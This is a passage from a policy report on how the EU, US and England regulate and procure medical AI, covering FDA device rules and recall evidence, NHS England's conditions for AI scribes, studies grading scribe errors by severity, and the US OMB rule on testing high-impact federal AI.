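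After sale, device makers have to report injuries. In the EU, they have 15 days from learning of a serious incident, 10 if a patient died or deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly, and two if the incident is a serious threat to public health. US makers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Device law doesn't require such reports from the maker of an AI scribe that isn't a device. Even where reporting is required, injuries that nobody traces to the software go unreported.

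Software also changes after sale, and a US maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree certain changes with the FDA in advance, and the tests each must pass. In UpDoc's clearance letter, the FDA confirmed that changes consistent with the plan need no new submission. The plan covers new languages, new insulin products and new ways of importing readings, among other things. Every automated test must pass, imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and the dosing logic must not change. Replacing the language model isn't on the published list, so that change would fall under the ordinary rules. Few public buyers of office software have comparable control over when a supplier replaces the underlying model.

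### One product in two systems

In the EU, software that summarises a patient's record and suggests a diagnosis to the doctor is in class IIa or higher, because doctors will use it to diagnose. If it covers cancer, it could be in class IIb or III. The maker can avoid medical device regulation by removing the diagnosis and declaring that the product only stores and retrieves documents. A product that only summarises is a borderline case, because leaving something out of a summary can change a diagnosis. England, under its own device rules, expects AI scribes to be registered as devices.

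In the US, a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain how the FDA now applies its four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines.
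3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A product that gives only one recommendation fails the third condition. But the FDA said in January 2026 that it does not intend to enforce device rules against such a product if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. The hypothetical product's status therefore depends on a few words in its declared purpose.

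| Declared purpose | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Stores and retrieves records | Not a device | Not a device |
| Lists possible diagnoses for a doctor, using symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | IIa, IIb or III, depending on the condition | Not a device, if it meets all four conditions |
| Gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | IIa, IIb or III | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
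| Also analyses the patient's scans | IIa, IIb or III | Regulated device |
| Alerts a doctor to a possible stroke or sepsis | IIb or III | Regulated device |
| Gives the diagnosis directly to patients | IIa, IIb or III | Regulated device |

The two systems differ most in how they treat severity. In the EU, extending a product from mild skin complaints to cancer raises its class. In the US, the same extension doesn't by itself change how the product is regulated, as long as the software works from records and the doctor has time to think. For example, Faruq and Deoras describe software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, against which the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules. The FDA does regulate software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay, because staff would have to act on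 the prediction immediately. A product that suggests cancer diagnoses could therefore need a notified body's approval in the EU but no review in the US.

The FDA focuses on urgency because automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, gets worse when people are in a hurry. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, since physicians in the Pakistani trial described earlier showed the same bias without facing a real emergency. The FDA also recommends that makers of exempt software describe their data, methods and validation results in plain language, which would help a buyer, but the agency does not check these descriptions before sale.

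Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the January guidance without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

### How much evidence authorised devices have

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that they could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Three devices (0.2%) had a study that measured outcomes for patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

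These figures may be somewhat low, since the search would miss an unregistered trial or one that didn't name the product. They also leave out tests on stored scans, which may be adequate for some products. Those tests can show that software finds tumours, but not whether patients do better when doctors have it.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) cites a finding that about half of authorised AI devices have such a study. If that share holds for the 903, makers recalled about 3% of the devices with a reported study and about 7% of those without.

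Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to its recall database in November 2024 and sorted the devices by whether they had no clinical validation, a retrospective test or a prospective trial. According to the American Hospital Association's summary, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recall events, most involving products without clinical validation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so a hospital that waited until a year after authorisation to buy would have avoided many of them.

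Ren and Caiani also found more recalls among devices with missing study information. They estimated that problems with how people used a device roughly tripled the hazard of recall, but the plausible range was from no effect to more than ten times the hazard.

The three studies don't prove that missing evidence caused the recalls. A popular product gives users more chances to find a fault, some recalls are software fixes, and a maker may have run a study that the public summary leaves out. The studies also draw on largely the same devices, so they aren't independent confirmations. They still show that a buyer shouldn't treat FDA clearance as proof of accuracy. The buyer needs to know which route the product took and what studies the maker submitted.

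In Optometry Times (2025), Dai, one of the recall researchers, proposed that regulators either require human studies before sale or let approvals expire unless the evidence is produced later. Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in stages, with trials in several hospitals after clearance. According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, they also suggest that health systems keep their own lists of AI tools, vet each one against local standards and track its performance. A public buyer could do that without waiting for the FDA.

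### How regulators have handled generative AI

In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Yet UpDoc's maker advertises it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The most likely explanation is that the FDA regards UpDoc's fixed dosing algorithm as the device function and the conversation as a way of entering data.

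Data entry errors can still hurt patients. If the model recorded a blood sugar reading of 60 as 160, the algorithm would correctly apply the doctor's rules to the wrong number. The FDA's public summary doesn't mention a language model or report how often the app misunderstands patients. The agency may have seen tests of this in the confidential file, but a hospital deciding whether to buy UpDoc would have to ask for them.

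Other products are getting closer. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The tool marks suspected abnormalities, whereas Harrison.ai's software drafts the radiology report. Harrison.ai announced in November that its software had received a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a maker closer contact with the FDA but no permission to sell. The agency also runs a pilot scheme that lets companies collect real-world data without first getting authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

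In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed on the paper's web page that it was neither policy nor draft guidance. The paper's central idea is a grid. One axis runs from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone whether to seek emergency care for chest pain is high risk, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. The grid would give severity a bigger role in the US system, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on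 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how the grid fits the three existing classes.

For evidence, the FDA borrows from the way doctors qualify. A device would first take a battery of tests on matters such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions. Sending every patient to hospital would count as a failure, as would sending too few. The maker would then confirm the results in one or more of these ways, listed from least to most demanding:

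- running the software on past cases
- running it on current cases with the outputs hidden from staff, known as shadow deployment
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- running a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Riskier devices would need more of these, and some devices would never need a prospective study. The maker would have to test the finished product as staff or patients will use it, so a strong score for the underlying model wouldn't be enough. Developers of foundation models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models.

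The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, an expert at a law firm that advises device makers, says the FDA has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. She also says the paper doesn't explain how makers should define a good output. Without that definition, they have no basis for setting a pass mark, a problem Ontario's buyers also faced.

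Patients, providers and firms submitted hundreds of comments on the proposals, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### The case against copying this system

Critics of heavy evidence requirements point first to cost and delay. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Both have a commercial interest, but the concern is legitimate. If a tool catches diseases that doctors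 miss, each month of delay leaves more patients undiagnosed. A developer would also probably replace a language model before a two-year trial of it ended.

Innolitics proposes collecting most of the evidence after the sale. Monitoring is essential for products that change, but patients are exposed to errors until somebody finds them. Suppose clinics use a tool on 50,000 patients a month, 1% of its outputs contain a serious error, and clinicians review 100 outputs at random. They would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one serious error in the first month, during which the tool would make about 500.

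Moderate testing before purchase needn't be slow or expensive. The 299-note check described for Ontario would take weeks and use about 50 hours of clinicians' time per product. A hospital could collect the notes through shadow deployment, with no risk that staff would act on them, and repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model. The check wouldn't show whether patients do better, but it would be more than Ontario asked for.

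Device law is hard to apply to general-purpose tools because it ties evidence to an intended purpose, and a chatbot that can answer almost any question has no single purpose to test. Its developer can also decline to declare a medical one. Commercial chatbots, including those that some clinicians use at work, currently fall outside the FDA's review. Firms also design specialised products to avoid regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many companies sticking to administrative tools until the rules are clearer. Stricter rules for declared medical products could push more firms and users towards tools that nobody has tested for medical use.

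A public buyer can avoid part of this problem because it knows what it is buying the tool for. A benefits agency that wants a general model to summarise medical evidence in disability claims can write down that purpose, list the errors that would lead to a wrongful refusal, and test the model on its own past claims. It would have to repeat this work for each new consequential use, but risk classes would keep the work manageable because uses such as drafting a meeting invitation would need no testing. Staff may still use the tool for untested purposes, much as doctors use drugs and devices outside their approved purposes, so the agency would also need to monitor how they use it.

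People also disagree about who should do the testing. Provider groups told the FDA that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Making developers responsible works better for a specialised device than for a general model, whose developer can't foresee every use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, which in her experience they don't always do, and that hospitals should also vet the tools themselves.

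A product can meet every legal requirement for medical devices and still be a poor purchase, because device regulators don't ask whether it saves staff time or is worth its price. A 510(k) compares it with an older device, not with what staff would achieve unaided. A public buyer that copied device regulation exactly would still need to check all three.

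## NHS England's conditions for buying AI scribes

England used to require suppliers to register their AI scribes as medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before joining the national list for the National Health Service (NHS). Ontario had no such requirement. Its Auditor General cited England's approach in May 2026. Eleven weeks later, the MHRA announced that scribes that only transcribe and summarise are not medical devices, and NHS England, the service's national body, stopped asking suppliers of those scribes for proof of registration.

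Registration never involved an outside test of accuracy, so its loss affects what buyers learn about injuries after a purchase more than the evidence they see beforehand.

### How the rules changed

NHS England published the first version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), NHS England told buyers to appoint a clinical safety officer, document the safety risks and assess data protection. The lawyer Madelin Sinclair McAusland explained in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that a scribe would count as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose.

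In October 2025 NHS England invited suppliers to apply to join a national list. Its notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), required suppliers to have their product registered as a Class I device, the lowest class, and to show that they monitored it after sale. The registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, and by October NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30.

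On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its guidance and NHS England revised both its own guidance and the registry notice. The revised notice no longer lists Class I registration or monitoring after sale among the things suppliers must demonstrate, but its opening paragraph still states that they "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". The law firm Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, written after the change, also advises suppliers that they will generally need registration to be listed. In its current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England asks for registration only "as applicable", which is the reading that fits the MHRA's position.

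### What suppliers and buyers have to show

| Requirement | What it involves | Who checks | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I registration (a condition of listing until July 2026) | The maker declares that its product complies with device law and registers it | No outside body certifies it before sale | None |
| DCB0129 | The supplier documents the product's clinical risks and how it controls them | The supplier, then the NHS buyer | None |
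| DCB0160 | The NHS body documents the risks of using the product in its own setting | The NHS body | None set nationally |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | The supplier completes a standard assessment and attaches certificates | A national procurement hub checks that the file is complete, and the buyer judges it | None |
| Supplier registry | The supplier sends evidence of benefit in the NHS, demonstration videos, answers about accuracy and bias, and a signed declaration | The same hub checks for completeness | None in the published criteria |

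DCB0129 and DCB0160 are clinical safety standards that work much like ISO 14971. The supplier or NHS body logs the hazards and writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both standards apply whether or not the product is a medical device, so they are now the main safety requirement for an ordinary scribe. They account for severity, which Ontario's scoring did not, but neither prescribes how many notes anyone must check, so a supplier can estimate that dangerous omissions are rare without counting them in a large sample.

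DTAC covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and usability. It helps buyers check whether a supplier handles patient data properly, but provides little evidence of whether the scribe's notes are correct.

Buyers have to set their own standard for accuracy. NHS England advises them to ask suppliers about rates of errors and omissions, including results from clinicians, and to audit notes once the scribe is in use. It gives an example target for system availability (99.9%) but none for the share of notes that should be free of serious errors.

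The registry's closest equivalent to Ontario's two-recording test is a set of videos, each up to three minutes long, that the supplier records to demonstrate its product. The supplier can choose a consultation that its product handles well, whereas Ontario's vendors could not choose their recordings. England was stricter about documents, since suppliers had to send their certificates with the application, while Ontario let vendors promise to provide them later.

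The hub can turn a supplier away for an incomplete file, but only the local NHS body can reject a product because its notes are poor. NHS England states that the local body is responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A hospital with a clinical safety team may assess products well, but a small general practice probably can't. The practice can ask for help from its integrated care board, the regional body that plans NHS services.

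Some buying is already moving from the local to the regional level. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its sole scribe supplier. A national accuracy test would also be feasible. If each product took 50 hours of clinicians' time, as estimated for Ontario, checking all 30 listed suppliers would take about 1,500 hours, and local buyers could then compare the results.

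### When a scribe becomes a medical device

Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), whether a scribe is a medical device depends on its declared purpose, as in the EU. A scribe is not a device if it only transcribes a consultation, summarises it, sorts the information into lists, suggests billing or diagnostic codes for conditions someone named aloud, or drafts a discharge letter for a clinician to review. It becomes a device if it offers "generated insights" such as possible diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself. A disclaimer that the product is "not for diagnosis" doesn't change its status if the maker's sales material implies that it is. In one of the MHRA's examples, a product that only summarises becomes a device because its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

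In Great Britain, as in the EU, software that counts as a medical device needs outside certification only if it is in Class IIa or higher. Great Britain still classifies software under rules taken from an older EU directive, which put most software devices in Class I, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. A scribe falls into Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", meaning that it makes a diagnosis by itself, provides decisive information for one, or is sold as able to do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. The MHRA's example is software that analyses a consultation and estimates the probability of a disease, if clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. A scribe that only suggested follow-up appointments could be a device and still be in Class I. The current EU rules are stricter, since they put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in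 Class IIa or higher.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that scribes go beyond dictation by selecting what is important enough to include, which can influence clinical decisions whatever the maker says the product is for. The college also expects more responsibility for errors to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the related complaint that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The industry body techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), welcomed the clarity.

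The MHRA was interpreting existing law, and its reading is defensible because the legal test is a product's purpose, and a summary of a conversation is not by itself a diagnosis. But the college has the better argument about risk. The MHRA, like ISO 14971, ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk, yet the main safeguard for an ordinary scribe is an instruction to check the note.

The maker of an AI scribe that falls outside medical device law has no duty under that law to watch for problems after sale or to report serious incidents, including near misses, to the MHRA. NHS staff can still report incidents through the health service's own system. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, asks hospital boards to fill some of the gap through contracts that let them monitor performance and respond when the supplier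 updates its AI model.

### Grading errors by severity

A supplier on the English registry has published one of the fullest examples of how to measure severity. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. The researchers generated the notes by running 25 mock general practice consultations through 18 versions of their system.

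Two doctors reviewed each note. They checked the note's sentences against the transcript for hallucinations, and the transcript's sentences against the note for clinically relevant omissions. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
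|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note, on average | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The percentages make the system look safer than the last row does. There were about 0.8 major errors per note. The 1.47% error rate is per sentence, and a note has about 29 sentences. The omission rate is low partly because the transcripts contain many sentences that no doctor would write down. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up over three-quarters of the major errors, so a buyer who checked only for hallucinations would have missed most of them.

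Fabricated statements made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were errors of negation, such as recording that a patient has a symptom they denied. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of the note that contains instructions for the next clinician.

The averages also hide large differences between versions of the system. Each version below produced 25 notes:

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Major errors per note |
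|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 1.1 |
| Extracting facts before writing the note (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 2.9 |
| Revised instructions and style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 0.4 |

Extracting the facts first made the notes much worse. A buyer therefore can't judge a scribe by its underlying model, and a supplier's update could invalidate a good test result. The drop from four major hallucinations to one could be chance, but the fall in major omissions is more convincing.

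Asgari and colleagues conclude that their refinements brought major errors below published rates for notes written by people. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the human figure, at least one error and four omissions per note, comes from an earlier study that did not grade errors by their risk to patients. Experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note, counting major and minor ones together, which is only slightly better than the human figure. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same consultations they used to refine their instructions, so results on new consultations might have been worse. The system worked from written transcripts, so the error rates don't include errors a scribe makes in transcribing speech in a real clinic.

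The authors had a commercial interest in the result. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, a preprint, lists the scribe company Tortus AI as an affiliation for all six authors, one of whom also worked at an NHS hospital trust. The company's *CREOLA* page presents the study as its own work. This is a reason for an independent team to repeat the measurement, but the company did publish unflattering results, and any buyer is free to copy its method.

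*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for research on AI medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the potential harm of the errors. Hallucination rates in those studies ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a buyer cannot simply use a published rate.

### What the trials measured

The main NHS evaluation covered nine services in London. In April 2025, the UK government announced the headline results, which were shorter appointments, more people seen in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, and more of each appointment spent focusing on the patient. NHS England reports that A&E departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift. *AI-Powered Notes Could Restore Face-to-Face Time in Consultations, Experts Suggest*, a local website's summary of a BMJ post, gives the other figures as 23.5% more direct interaction with patients and 8.2% shorter appointments. The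 headline results don't cover errors in the notes or what happened to patients afterwards.

NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) told clinicians that scribes could save them "up to 2 or 3 minutes" per consultation. An 8.2% reduction would save about 50 seconds in a ten-minute general practitioner (GP) appointment, or two and a half minutes in a half-hour hospital one. NHS England's figure may also include typing after the patient has left, but a GP practice shouldn't count on saving that much when working out whether a scribe is worth the price.

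The randomised trials are American and give stronger evidence about the effects on staff. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a trial by Lukac and colleagues that assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Physicians with either scribe reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* summarises three randomised trials, the first of which is probably the same one:

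| Trial | Time | Workload or burnout | Errors in notes | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at an academic centre | Note-writing time down about 9.5% | Some reductions | Some clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct | None reported in the review |
| Trial that introduced the scribe to groups in stages | None reported in the review | Less exhaustion and disengagement | None reported in the review | None reported in the review |
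| Crossover trial of two scribes | Less time on notes | Less burnout | None reported in the review | None reported in the review |

These trials were mainly about doctors' well-being, which is a legitimate reason to buy a scribe. They provide much less evidence about safety. The first trial shows that serious errors occurred in real use and that physicians caught some of them. To count the errors physicians missed, which are the ones that matter to patients, researchers would have had to compare signed notes with recordings.

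Even the time savings are uncertain. When the systematic review pooled studies of documentation time, the result was compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a non-randomised US pilot, shows that the estimate can depend on how time is measured. Most physicians reported saving hours each week outside clinic time, but system logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The log figure covered only the heaviest users, so the average for all participants could have been lower.

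### Rule-breaking and errors in use

NHS staff began using scribes before the national checks existed. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, five months before the registry opened, and found that 14% used one. Some of those products may have met the April guidance, so the survey doesn't measure how much of this use broke the rules. A briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve, *NHS England sets out the rules for safe use* (2026), nonetheless describes a "Wild West" market that the registry was supposed to bring to order. In Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*, Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, calls the registry a "tactical response" to how the NHS was using the technology.

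NHS England responded mainly by tightening the conditions for buyers. It told NHS bodies not to sign contracts with suppliers that fail national or local requirements. It also limited pilots to four months and barred organisations from using them to bypass the rules. Four months is ample time to check several hundred notes against recordings, but NHS England doesn't specify how many to check. It also acknowledges in its guidance that some staff may use unapproved products on their own, which a list of suppliers cannot prevent.

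Some clinicians also failed to tell patients that a scribe was listening, although NHS guidance says they should do so at the start. Two patients told Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, that they felt "violated" when they found out later. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on 44 accounts, including these two, from people who chose to respond, and on a separate poll of 4,039 adults.

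Several patients had found errors that staff had missed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four of the cases that Healthwatch gathered:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
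- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

All four would probably count as major under Asgari and colleagues' definition, even though the first involves a single missing word. They show that human review sometimes fails, but accounts from volunteers can't show how often. Healthwatch also says nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. One patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than usual.

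The GP survey gives a rough idea of how often scribes make errors. Of the 141 GPs who used a scribe, 45 (32%) saw errors often or always, and 20 (14%) reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 55% rated the scribe's notes better than their standard ones. Scribes may write fuller notes that occasionally contain a dangerous mistake, which could explain both results.

The NHS is adopting scribes before better evidence is available. NHS England has told organisations to introduce them "at pace", and its national support will start with outpatient clinics. In November 2026, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a page from the NHS-backed innovation network Health Innovation West Midlands, still described the impact on cost and safety as "not well understood". England's health safety investigators plan to publish a report in summer 2027 on the use of scribes in hospitals, according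 to the trade site MedDeviceGuide.

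## The US federal rule on testing high-impact AI

US federal agencies have a general duty to test AI before they use it in decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. By contrast, neither Ontario nor England required clinics to measure an AI scribe's accuracy before using it on patients. The US duty covers every kind of AI, including generative tools that no regulator treats as medical devices.

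The testing rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 3 April 2025, along with M-25-22, the buying rule described earlier. Both replaced memoranda from 2024, and M-25-21 kept many of the earlier safeguards.

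### Which uses are high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, binding or otherwise significant consequences for any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
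- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, assessing risk in immigration and asylum cases, deciding benefit claims, screening applicants for federal jobs, and translating statements that directly inform an official decision. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its testing requirements.

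OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. AI that contributes to a decision in one of the 15 categories counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for that decision, but OMB doesn't define "principal".

The 2024 rule had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" (DOJ, *AI Inventory*, 2025). According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), they covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. An AI-generated summary that an official reads before deciding a disability claim would probably have met that test. Under the current wording, an agency can argue that the claim file is the basis for the decision and the summary is only an aid.

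### What agencies have to do

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
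7. Collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

The tests must reflect the results that the agency expects in real use. Many agencies only rent access to a model and cannot inspect its code or training data, but OMB still requires testing. It suggests that these agencies either send queries to the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

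The first alternative is usually good enough for generative AI. For example, reviewers can check 299 clinical notes for serious errors without access to the model that wrote them. The second has the same weakness as Ontario's test, in which the vendors worked unobserved.

In the impact assessment, the agency states the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The comparison with the existing process could supply the baseline that Ontario lacked. But OMB lets agencies support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an agency can meet the requirement without measuring how often its staff make errors unaided.

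A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official must sign. The signature makes a named person responsible, which neither Ontario's scoring nor England's registry did for accuracy. But the reviewer cannot block the system. OMB also encourages agencies to give the decision to an official accountable for what the system is meant to achieve, and that official may well be the person who wanted it.

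### No result that counts as a failure

M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate, minimum number of test cases or scale for the severity of errors. Agencies must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that is "not performing at an appropriate level". Each agency decides what level is appropriate, and OMB doesn't require it to set that level before testing.

Suppose an agency tests a tool that summarises medical evidence in disability claims. It runs the tool on 20 past claims and finds that three summaries omit a diagnosis that would have decided the case. The reviewer records the problem, and the responsible official accepts the risk and signs. The agency has then met the requirements for testing and assessment, even though 15% of the summaries in its own test contained a serious error. Even if all 20 summaries had been correct, the true error rate could still have been as high as 14%,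 by the formula applied earlier to Ontario's recordings.

There are good reasons not to set a single maximum error rate. The rule covers robots, facial recognition, medical diagnosis and translation, and one limit would not suit them all. A fixed limit might also exclude a tool that makes fewer errors than the staff it assists.

But OMB could have required each agency to choose its own limit and write it down before testing. Medical device makers already have to do this under ISO 14971, which sets no numerical limit either. An official whose agency had committed to at most one serious omission in 200 summaries would find it much harder to approve a system that made three in 20.

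### Four ways out

Agencies can avoid some or all of the seven practices in four ways.

| Route | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The use does not meet the definition | The agency | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision |
| A presumed use is not high-impact | An official, who notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing | The use is in one of the 15 categories but does not meet the definition |
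| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer, who certifies it | The pilot is limited in scale and duration |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Following a practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations |

The first two routes often rely on the same argument about "principal basis". In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter said that many agencies used this argument to decide that a presumed use was not high-impact. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said that it can be hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

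Her test would cover many more systems, including some that barely affect the result. But it would also cover the case summary that an official reads before deciding, where an omission could easily go unnoticed.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* on 27 August 2026. It advises agencies that using AI to screen résumés, and even to score and rank candidates, is typically not high-impact under certain conditions. The main condition is that an official independently reviews the application documents and justifies the decision from them. OPM reasons that the official's own review is then the basis for the decision. OPM consulted OMB, but the interpretation is OPM's own, and agencies remain responsible for their decisions.

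The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says that a use of AI is high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the documents, whatever the official procedure. When an agency uses AI to check eligibility, OPM also expects the agency to establish the tool's accuracy by sampling. An official who rejects a candidate cannot simply repeat the AI's reasons.

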